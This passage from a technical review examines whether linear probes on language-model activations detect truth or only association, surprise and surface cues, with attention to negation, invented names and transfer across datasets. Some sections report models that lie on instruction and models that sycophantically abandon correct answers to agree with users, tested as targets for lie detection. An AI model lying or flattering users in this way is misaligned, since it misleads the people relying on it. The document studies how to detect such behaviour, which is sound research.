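If a training set contains both *cities* and *neg_cities*, two names that belong together make a statement true in one half and false in the other. In the formula, $t_P$ cancels, leaving $\theta_A+\theta_N=4t_G$. Marks and Tegmark found that adding *neg_cities* improved their probes' average accuracy on other datasets. Most of the gain came from *neg_sp_en_trans*, the negated Spanish translations, where a probe that relied on association would have done worst.

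Bürger and colleagues built a lie detector on the same principle. It learns the general truth direction from simple affirmative and negated statements. According to Bürger's summary of *Truth is Universal*, the detector was 94% accurate on simple statements and 95% accurate on 52 more realistic scenarios in which the model itself lied or told the truth. On those scenarios, logistic regression was 79% accurate and contrast-consistent search was 73% accurate.

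The scenarios are much less like a table of cities and countries, so links between pairs of names probably explain little of the 95%. But the scenarios may contain other cues, such as the instructions that led the model to lie.

This approach works less well on some models because their truth directions are less stable. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that not every model has a consistent truth direction, and that more capable models have more consistent ones, particularly under negation.

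### What a negation test can't settle

Good performance on negated statements doesn't completely rule out that the probe is reading association. A model could check whether two names belong together, then reverse the result if the sentence contains "not". This would give the right answer for all four versions of the Paris sentence. But it would wrongly classify "Marie Curie was born in Paris" as true, because Curie and Paris belong together.

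The *cities* statements can't expose this error because they all use one relation. If a city and a country are closely linked, the city is usually in that country. Schouten and Bloem's second direction could therefore represent either the truth of "Paris is in France" or just the link between the names.

Two other experiments by Poulis and colleagues give some evidence on this. In the first, they trained a probe on sums such as "37 + 15 = 52", where the false results were wrong by between 1 and 10. At layer 25, the probe's AUROC averaged 0.96 across three kinds of city statements: affirmative, negated, and joined in pairs by "and". AUROC cannot exceed 1, so it must have been at least 0.86 on the negated statements.

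The sums contain no place names and no "not". If the probe had learned from them to detect low surprise or association, it should have ranked the negated city statements backwards. It did not, which is good evidence that the later layers of this model represent something more general than either. Transfer from sums with two operations was weaker, although it rose to 0.96 when the prompt also asked the model to judge whether the statement was correct.

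The second experiment used statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." The false statements give the wrong number, so the links between the cities and Germany are not enough to determine the label. A probe trained on *cities* did much worse on these statements. Even a probe trained on similar statements with only two cities had an AUROC of 0.57, while one trained on the five-city statements had 0.82.

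So the activations contain some information about whether the count is right, but mostly not along the direction that works for simpler statements. Poulis and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of the task, though the counting statements' greater length could also contribute. Either way, the direction that works for simple facts seems to track whether a statement fits something the model has recalled, and it doesn't work as well for truths that take several steps to work out.

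### How a comparison becomes a straight line

The small network that Ravfogel and colleagues trained is one example of how a model could compare a statement with what it has learned. The subject brings up the expected object, and the vectors partly cancel if the stated object matches it. A true statement therefore leaves a shorter vector than a false one:

$$L_{\text{false}}^2-L_{\text{true}}^2=2(\alpha_1\alpha_2+\beta_1\beta_2)>0,$$

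where $L_{\text{true}}$ and $L_{\text{false}}$ are the two lengths, and the four positive weights set how strongly the subject and object contribute.

A linear probe can't read this difference in length directly, because false statements about different subjects leave vectors that point in different directions, and no single line has all the false statements at one end. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that no linear classifier can separate the two classes at the object's position unless the network rescales the activation to a fixed length.

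An example shows why rescaling helps. If all four weights equal 1, the squared length is 0 for a true statement and 4 for a false one. Suppose the activation also has a part of length 1 that is the same for every statement and at right angles to the rest. The total length is then 1 for a true statement and $\sqrt5$ for a false one. Rescaling the activation to length 1 leaves the fixed part at 1 for a true statement but shrinks it to $1/\sqrt5\approx0.45$ for a false one, so a probe can read truth from that part alone.

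In a version where 99% of the training sequences were true, the network memorised the facts within about 1,000 batches, but true and false sequences became linearly separable only after about 7,500. When every training sequence was true, the fully trained network never developed the separation.

### Does the same thing happen in larger models?

Ravfogel and colleagues also trained small transformers on sentences from CounterFact, one relation at a time. In CounterFact, the object in a false sentence is true of some other subject in the same relation. For the relation they report in detail, which is about where people work, the last layer separated true and false statements almost perfectly by the end of training.

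They then tested Llama 3 8B, which had already been trained on ordinary text. On CounterFact statements about the languages people speak, a linear classifier was more than 95% accurate in all the middle and later layers. After two false statements, the model gave the correct language less than a quarter of the probability it gave after two true ones (a factor of about 4.5). Moving the layer 11 activations towards the average for true statements tended to raise the correct language's probability again.

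These results show that Llama 3 8B separates true from false statements and that the separation affects its predictions. They don't show that it uses the same mechanism as the small network, which Ravfogel and colleagues call a proof of concept. The 95% figure could reflect either truth or association, because all the statements come from one relation and the false ones were made by swapping objects.

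In the small network, being true and belonging together are the same by design, because the "true" attribute is the most frequent one. The false attributes are drawn uniformly at random, so no wrong answer is closely linked to any subject. Real errors are less evenly spread. People who are wrong about Curie's birthplace are much more likely to say Paris than Montevideo.

### Does detecting a mismatch count as reading truth?

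Whether the probe reads truth or association depends partly on what the network retrieves. If it retrieves everything it links with Marie Curie, Paris will match regardless of the relation in the sentence, which is association. If it retrieves only Warsaw for "Marie Curie was born in", Paris will not match, which is much closer to checking a fact. Ravfogel and colleagues' artificial data has only one relation, and they point out that with several, the network would have to store a separate attribute for each.

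Some evidence suggests that larger models do keep track of the relation. *Relation Before Entity* (2026) copied activations from one factual prompt into another. In the middle layers, this could transfer the relation without the entity. For example, copying from a prompt about another country's official language could make a model answer "French" when its own prompt was about France. The relation became detectable before the entity in all 16 combinations of model and threshold. A model that works this way has the information needed to reject Paris as Curie's birthplace, but the experiment didn't test whether a truth probe uses it.

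A mismatch detector also depends on the model's training text. If most of that text described camels as storing water in their humps, "Camels store fat in their humps" would be the mismatch. This is a serious problem for checking facts about the world, but it matters less for Marks and Tegmark's stated goal of finding out whether a model believes a statement. For that purpose, a detector that accounts for both the relation and the word "not" would be close to what researchers want.

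It's also unclear whether the general truth direction is one basic feature of the model. A reader of Bürger's summary asked whether it could be a combination of other features, which might fail on a different kind of text, and Bürger agreed that this was possible. But the direction still worked on new topics, new types of statement, and sentences that ended with an exclamation mark instead of a full stop.

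### Statements about things that don't exist

Invented names are another way to tell association from mismatch, because the model has no stored link between them. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad used three kinds of pairs: cities and countries, medicines and diseases, and nouns in word definitions. They made false statements by pairing real names wrongly, and statements that are neither true nor false by using invented names, similar to "The city of Velmora is in Tarsund".

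An association detector should give this sentence a low score, like a false statement, since nothing links the two names. Ravfogel and colleagues' formula leads to a different prediction. A name the network has never seen contributes nothing to retrieve or compare. With all the weights equal to 1, the squared lengths would be:

| Subject and object | Squared length |
|---|---|
| Real names, correctly paired | 0 |
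| One real name and one invented | 2 |
| Real names, wrongly paired | 4 |
| Two invented names | 0 |

A pure mismatch detector would therefore classify the sentence about Velmora as true, because nothing contradicts it. A large model wouldn't follow the formula exactly, since it builds invented names from familiar tokens and may also encode that the names are unfamiliar. But the predictions differ enough that researchers could test them by training a probe only on real cities and checking where it places the invented ones.

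Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad instead included the third group in training. They used probes with separate directions for "is true" and "is false" and averaged the results over 16 models. If true and false statements lay at opposite ends of one line, with statements about invented things in the middle, the two directions should be exact opposites, with a cosine of −1. They were less opposed than that, especially for the probe that generalised best. This suggests that statements about invented things differ from the others in some way besides where they fall between true and false.

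*Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) relabelled training statements that are neither true nor false, retrained the probe, and counted how many of its truth judgements flipped. Statements about unfamiliar, invented things moved the probe's decision boundary most, particularly for word definitions. Claims from well-known fiction moved it less and formed tighter clusters.

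Fiction is a useful test case because its names can be strongly associated even when statements about them aren't factually true. "Sherlock Holmes lives in Baker Street" joins two names that belong together, although Holmes never existed. The smaller shifts suggest that familiarity affects how a model represents a statement, but they don't show whether a probe trained only on real facts would classify the sentence about Holmes as true.

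### Right names, wrong relation

The most direct way to break the link between truth and association is to write false statements about names that belong together. One way is to use two relations that take the same kind of object and exchange the answers:

| | Warsaw | Paris |
|---|---|---|
| Marie Curie was born in ... | true | false |
| Marie Curie earned her doctorate in ... | false | true |

Each pair of names appears once in a true statement and once in a false one, so a probe that detects only whether the names belong together would be 50% accurate. The same is true of a probe that detects only one of the cities or only the relation. A probe can succeed only if the activations combine all three parts of the statement.

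Surprise could still be a cue, because a model that has learned Curie's biography will assign lower probability to the false statements. Adding "not" to all four reverses the labels, and the more surprising statements are then usually the true ones. Across all eight statements, association is balanced between true and false, and surprise largely is too.

Databases already contain much of the material for this. Wu and Wei's relations include given names and family names, so these could be used to produce "The family name of Genichi Kawakami is Gen'ichi". The given name and the family name both resemble part of the full name, so this would also remove the spelling cue in their original pair, where the false answer was "Angelo". The dataset builder would have to drop subjects for whom both relations have the same answer, such as people who studied in the city where they were born.

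The main datasets of Azaria and Mitchell, Marks and Tegmark, and Wu and Wei contain no falsehoods made this way. The closest evidence comes from Bai and colleagues' prompting study, where the models had the most trouble with wrong objects directly linked to the subject. This suggests that a link between two names can make a model more likely to classify a false claim as true, but the study didn't test probes.

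A straightforward test would be to train a probe on ordinary object swaps and evaluate it on the exchanged answers, using only facts the model knows. An AUROC near 0.5 would suggest that the probe relies on association, and a score close to its usual one would show that it also uses the relation. Researchers would need to repeat the test at several layers, because Poulis and colleagues' probe ranked negated statements backwards in early layers and correctly in later ones.

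## Does a probe trained on one kind of falsehood recognise another?

*How High Is 0.6?* reports that a classifier trained only on the words of *larger_than* statements, without any activations, has an accuracy of 0.99 on held-out *larger_than* statements and 0.00 on *smaller_than* statements. It had learned that the larger number should come first. Testing on held-out *larger_than* statements couldn't reveal this because they have the same form as the training statements.

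A probe can fail in the same way, so testing it on falsehoods made by another method is more informative than testing it on more of the kind it was trained on.

### What a transfer test adds

The earlier formula for the difference of means shows why. Let $\tau=t-f$ be the contribution of truth itself, and let $a$ and $b$ be the average traces that two constructions, A and B, leave in the false statements. A probe trained on A has the direction $\tau-a$. In B, the true and false statements differ on average by $\tau-b$. The average gap between their scores is

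$$(\tau-a)^{\top}(\tau-b)=|\tau|^2-\tau^{\top}(a+b)+a^{\top}b.$$

When the test statements also come from A, the gap becomes $|\tau-a|^2$, which can't be negative. Even if the model represented nothing about truth ($\tau=0$), the gap would be $|a|^2$, so the probe could look accurate.

With a different construction and $\tau=0$, the gap is $a^{\top}b$. If the two traces are at right angles, the gap is zero and the probe would do no better than chance. If they point in opposite directions, the probe ranks statements backwards.

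But $a^{\top}b$ is positive if the constructions share a cue. Random substitutions and object swaps both tend to produce improbable sentences with mismatched names, so a probe could transfer between them by detecting either the improbability or the mismatch. Good transfer rules out only the cues that the two constructions don't share.

### Results across constructions

Marks and Tegmark trained probes on number comparisons or on statements about cities made false by swapping, then tested them on all their other truth datasets. These included claims about companies made false by random substitution, CounterFact statements made false by swapping the object, and CommonClaim statements written by GPT-3. None of the test sets consisted of falsehoods deliberately made close to the truth.

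The table combines some of their results with those of other studies. The scores are accuracies except in the last row, which gives an AUROC. All but the last row are for models released in 2023.

| Trained on | Tested on | Model | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random substitutions | Scientific claims written by ChatGPT | Llama 2-7B | 0.83 | Azaria and Mitchell |
| Random substitutions | Near misses | Llama 2-7B | 0.74 | Servedio and colleagues |
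| Comparisons with "larger" | Comparisons with "smaller" | LLaMA-2-13B; 70B | 0.07; 0.55 | Marks and Tegmark |
| Comparisons with "larger" and "smaller" | Swapped translations | LLaMA-2-13B; 70B | 0.97; 0.97 | Marks and Tegmark |
| Swapped cities | The same statements with "not" | LLaMA-2-13B; 70B | 0.75; 0.37 | Marks and Tegmark |
| Swapped cities, with and without "not" | Swapped translations with "not" | LLaMA-2-13B; 70B | 0.96; 0.99 | Marks and Tegmark |
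| Sums with results wrong by 1 to 10 | City statements: plain, negated and joined by "and" | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.96 | Poulis and colleagues |

Probes trained on number comparisons also work on Spanish translations, which is impressive because the two kinds of statement look almost nothing alike. Marks and Tegmark report more than 95% accuracy in both larger models for all three kinds of probe they tried, including one that needs no labels. A classifier trained only on the words of the comparisons scores 0.49 on the translations, so shared wording can't explain the result.

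When a probe trained on one kind of falsehood recognises another, it could be partly detecting how improbable the statements are to the model. True translations are nearly always more probable than false ones, and a model that can compare numbers may also assign higher probability to true comparisons.

The result for negated translations is better evidence that the probe isn't just detecting surprising text, because most of the true statements in that test are the less probable ones. Classifying by words alone again gives only chance accuracy (0.50). But this probe was trained and tested on swaps, so the result gives little evidence about other kinds of falsehood. The probe trained on sums comes closest to avoiding both problems, since its test includes negated statements and its training falsehoods are altered numbers.

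The 70-billion-parameter model's score of 0.37 on negated cities is puzzling, because larger models usually transfer better. The probe may have relied on the association between a city and its country. It may also have memorised some pairs, since the test repeats every city and country from training. Testing it on negated statements about new cities would help distinguish between these explanations.

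Marks and Tegmark's plots offer some visual evidence of transfer to the more varied datasets. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction in which *cities* activations varied most also separated true from false statements in other datasets, including some from earlier work.

### Do different kinds of truth share a direction?

Ying and colleagues tested whether probes trained on one kind of truth work on others in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They presented each claim as the assistant's reply in a chat and averaged the activations over its tokens. Every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on its own kind of truth, and probes trained on definitional, empirical, logical, fictional or ethical truth also worked well on the others. For example, a probe trained on definitions reached 0.99 on empirical facts.

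The false claims in four of these datasets came from the same mixture of edits. Transfer among the four therefore tests whether a probe generalises to new subjects more than whether it generalises to new ways of making statements false, and the word "not" could be a shared cue.

In the ethical dataset, by contrast, the assistant judges an action by replying "This is wrong" or "This is not wrong", and either reply can be correct. A probe couldn't succeed just by detecting "not", so good transfer to this dataset is stronger evidence that different kinds of falsehood have something in common. Ying and colleagues didn't report separate results for each type of edit.

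The probes did much worse on two datasets about lying, with AUROCs of about 0.55. One contained sycophantic answers, in which the model dropped its original answer to a science or mathematics question to agree with a user who claimed to be an expert. Each sycophantic answer had a control with the same question and user biography, but in the control the user preferred the model's original answer and the model kept it.

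The failure on sycophantic answers matters because these answers can be plainly false. Ying and colleagues got similar results when they kept only questions that the model had first answered correctly. But the format also changed from a full factual claim to a choice such as "(D)", and agreeing with the user may make a wrong answer less surprising.

The other dataset used Azaria and Mitchell's statements after a prompt asking the model to pretend to be dishonest. Ying and colleagues counted the true statements as lies because they went against the user's request. The AUROC was 0.55, whereas a probe that tracked literal truth should score near 0 and one that tracked obedience to the prompt should score near 1.

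In the other direction, a probe trained on this dataset had an AUROC of 0.28 on the five ordinary kinds of truth. Its training labels were reversed, so this is equivalent to an AUROC of 0.72 for detecting ordinary truth.

### Does poor transfer mean there is no shared direction?

Ying and colleagues argue that a probe's failure to transfer between datasets doesn't rule out a general truth direction, because a probe trained on all their datasets together worked well on each of them. A probe trained on one dataset may learn a mixture of general and dataset-specific directions, and the specific ones can make it fail on other datasets.

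However, the combined probe was trained on examples from every dataset it was tested on. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that it could therefore be a sum of several specific directions. A stricter test leaves one dataset out of training and tests the probe on it.

*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) used this stricter test. Training on three datasets instead of TruthfulQA alone improved transfer to an unseen set of science questions by 31 percentage points for Qwen2-7B, 42 for Mistral-7B and 24 for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The older GPT-2 models improved by at most 5 points.

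In the same paper, a probe trained on TruthfulQA failed to transfer to HaluEval, scoring between 0.18 and 0.47, although a probe trained on HaluEval itself reached 0.99. The paper's explanation is that a truth direction is present for HaluEval but differs from the one the probe learned on TruthfulQA.

Surface cues are another possible explanation. *Judging by the Cover* found that correct and hallucinated answers in HaluEval's question-answering data differ in length. The probe that scored 0.99 may have been detecting length, and if the length difference is reversed in TruthfulQA, that could produce scores below 0.5.

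*The Confidence Manifold* also reports that the two probes' directions are almost at right angles, with a cosine of about 0.08 in size. This is weaker evidence than it sounds. Ying and colleagues found that probes could transfer well even when their ordinary cosine was close to zero, because most dimensions of the activations hardly vary. They used a weighted version instead:

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A,w_B)=\frac{w_A^{\top}\Sigma w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^{\top}\Sigma w_A}\sqrt{w_B^{\top}\Sigma w_B}},$$

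where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the test activations. This measure explained 98% of the variation in transfer scores, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine.

The close fit isn't very surprising, because the formula gives the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test statements. If one probe classifies those statements almost perfectly, another probe with closely correlated scores will also do well. The formula therefore measures how closely two probes agree on a dataset, but not whether they agree because of truth or a shared cue.

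### From simple statements to exam questions

Bao and colleagues trained probes on simple statements about six topics, including animals, cities, chemical symbols and inventors. Most of the falsehoods came from random substitution or object swaps. As a check, they trained probes on a version of Llama-3.1-8B with random weights. On one topic, the AUROCs fell from 1.0 to between 0.50 and 0.58. This shows that the information comes from the model's training, but during training a model also learns what is surprising and which names belong together.

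They then tested whether probes trained on affirmative statements worked on negated ones:

| Model | Topics with an AUROC above 0.5 |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base and chat | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B, base and chat | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base and instruct | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, base | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, instruct | 6 of 6 |

The trend is clear, but the standard for success is low. A probe with an AUROC of 0.55 would pass, although it would have little practical use.

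Probes trained on both affirmative and negated statements also passed this standard for pairs of statements joined by "and" or "or" in Llama-3.1-8B. On three topics, they did better with "and" than with "or". The test pairs reused facts from the training data, so only the logical form was new.

The falsehoods in MMLU differ more in construction, since they are nearly correct options written for exams. Bao and colleagues took 50 questions from each of 57 subjects and paired each question with its correct answer and one wrong answer. The probes trained on simple statements generally had higher AUROCs on these pairs than probes trained on MMLU itself.

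Building the training data the same way as the test data doesn't always help. Simple statements may be better training data than exam questions because the model has learned more of the facts in them. If the model hasn't learned the answer to an exam question, the label provides little information about how the model represents truth.

However, each answer in this test was a single letter after a list of options. A capable model usually gives the correct letter a higher probability than the others, so the probe could also have transferred by detecting how probable the answer was.

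Bao and colleagues also used a probe to filter Llama-3.1-8B's own answers to TriviaQA questions. Of the sampled answers, 55.3% were correct. The probe accepted 80.3% of the sampled answers, and 64.1% of those it accepted were correct. It therefore accepted 93% of the correct answers but also 65% of the wrong ones, for an overall accuracy of 67%.

This is better than the 59% that Servedio and colleagues got with TriviaQA statements, but they kept only questions that their model answered correctly about half the time. The difference may come from the choice of questions as well as the models and probes.

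### What else changes between test sets?

A probe's score may drop for reasons other than the change in falsehoods. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's three datasets are useful for comparison because they are all constructed the same way. Each also states every pair both with and without "not", as *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* describes.

A probe was trained to sort statements about cities into true, false and neither. The table gives its Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect sorting and 0 for guessing.

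| Model | Cities | Drugs and conditions | Word definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.97 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.96 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.96 | 0.38 | 0.50 |

The score for Llama-3.2-3B falls from 0.96 to 0.38 even though the false statements are made in the same way. The model may know less about drugs than about cities, or the template may affect the score. Some of the drug labels may also be wrong.

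Difficulty can have a similar effect. Poulis and colleagues used the same method to make false arithmetic results for one, two and three operations. A probe trained on one operation did much worse on two and worse still on three. A probe trained on two operations still had an AUROC below 0.65 on three. The model may not have worked out the harder results, in which case no probe could check them.

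The prompt format also affects a probe's scores. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) trained probes on plain statements and tested them on held-out statements from Marks and Tegmark's datasets in chat format. The AUROC was 0.92 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.99 for Qwen 3 8B. The scores shifted as a whole but stayed in mostly the same order, so a probe that still ranks statements well could have poor accuracy at a fixed threshold.

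Poulis and colleagues found a larger effect from adding a question. They put "Is the following correct?" before the same statements and trained new probes. For simple facts, the new probes' directions were almost at right angles to the old ones in some layers, and the old probes' scores dropped sharply in certain layers.

A probe may score badly on a new test set because the set is hard or because the probe transfers poorly. To distinguish these, researchers can train a second probe on statements made the same way as the test set and compare the two scores, as Marks and Tegmark did. If both probes do badly, the model may not know the facts, or the labels may be poor. If only the transferred probe does badly, the direction it learned is the more likely problem.

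### An experiment that would isolate the falsehoods

No study seems to have compared all five constructions on the same facts. Servedio and colleagues tested probes trained on random substitutions and near misses, but the two training sets contained different facts. In *KGQuiz*, Bai and colleagues compared four ways of choosing a wrong answer, but they questioned models instead of training probes.

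A controlled version could use people whose birthplace and birth year the model already gives correctly. Each true sentence would follow the pattern "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867." Researchers would make the five kinds of false version introduced at the start, which for Curie used Montevideo, Ulm, Kraków, 1869 and the penicillin claim.

Whoever writes the claims from scratch should also restate the true fact, so that their style doesn't reveal the label. Half of the sentences should put the year before the place. Otherwise, the altered year would always be the last word and the altered city never would be.

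The researchers would put each person in either the training or the test group and train one probe on each set of falsehoods. Testing all five probes on all five sets would give 25 scores per layer. With 1,000 people in the test group, each set would have 2,000 test statements, and an accuracy near 80% would have a margin of error of just under two percentage points.

It is most useful to compare different probes on the same test set. Suppose that, on a test set of near misses, a probe trained on near misses scores 0.90 and one trained on random cities scores 0.75. The facts, templates and test falsehoods are the same for both, so the 0.15 difference comes from the training falsehoods. Comparing one probe's scores across the first four test sets would show which falsehoods are harder to detect. The fifth test set is less comparable because its claims are about other facts.

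The researchers should also run all 25 pairings with a classifier that sees only the words. If it transfers from one construction to another, the two share a surface cue. This test wouldn't show whether a probe relies on how surprising a statement is or how strongly its terms are associated, and all five constructions might share those cues. Adding negated copies of the test sentences would help expose a probe that relied on either.
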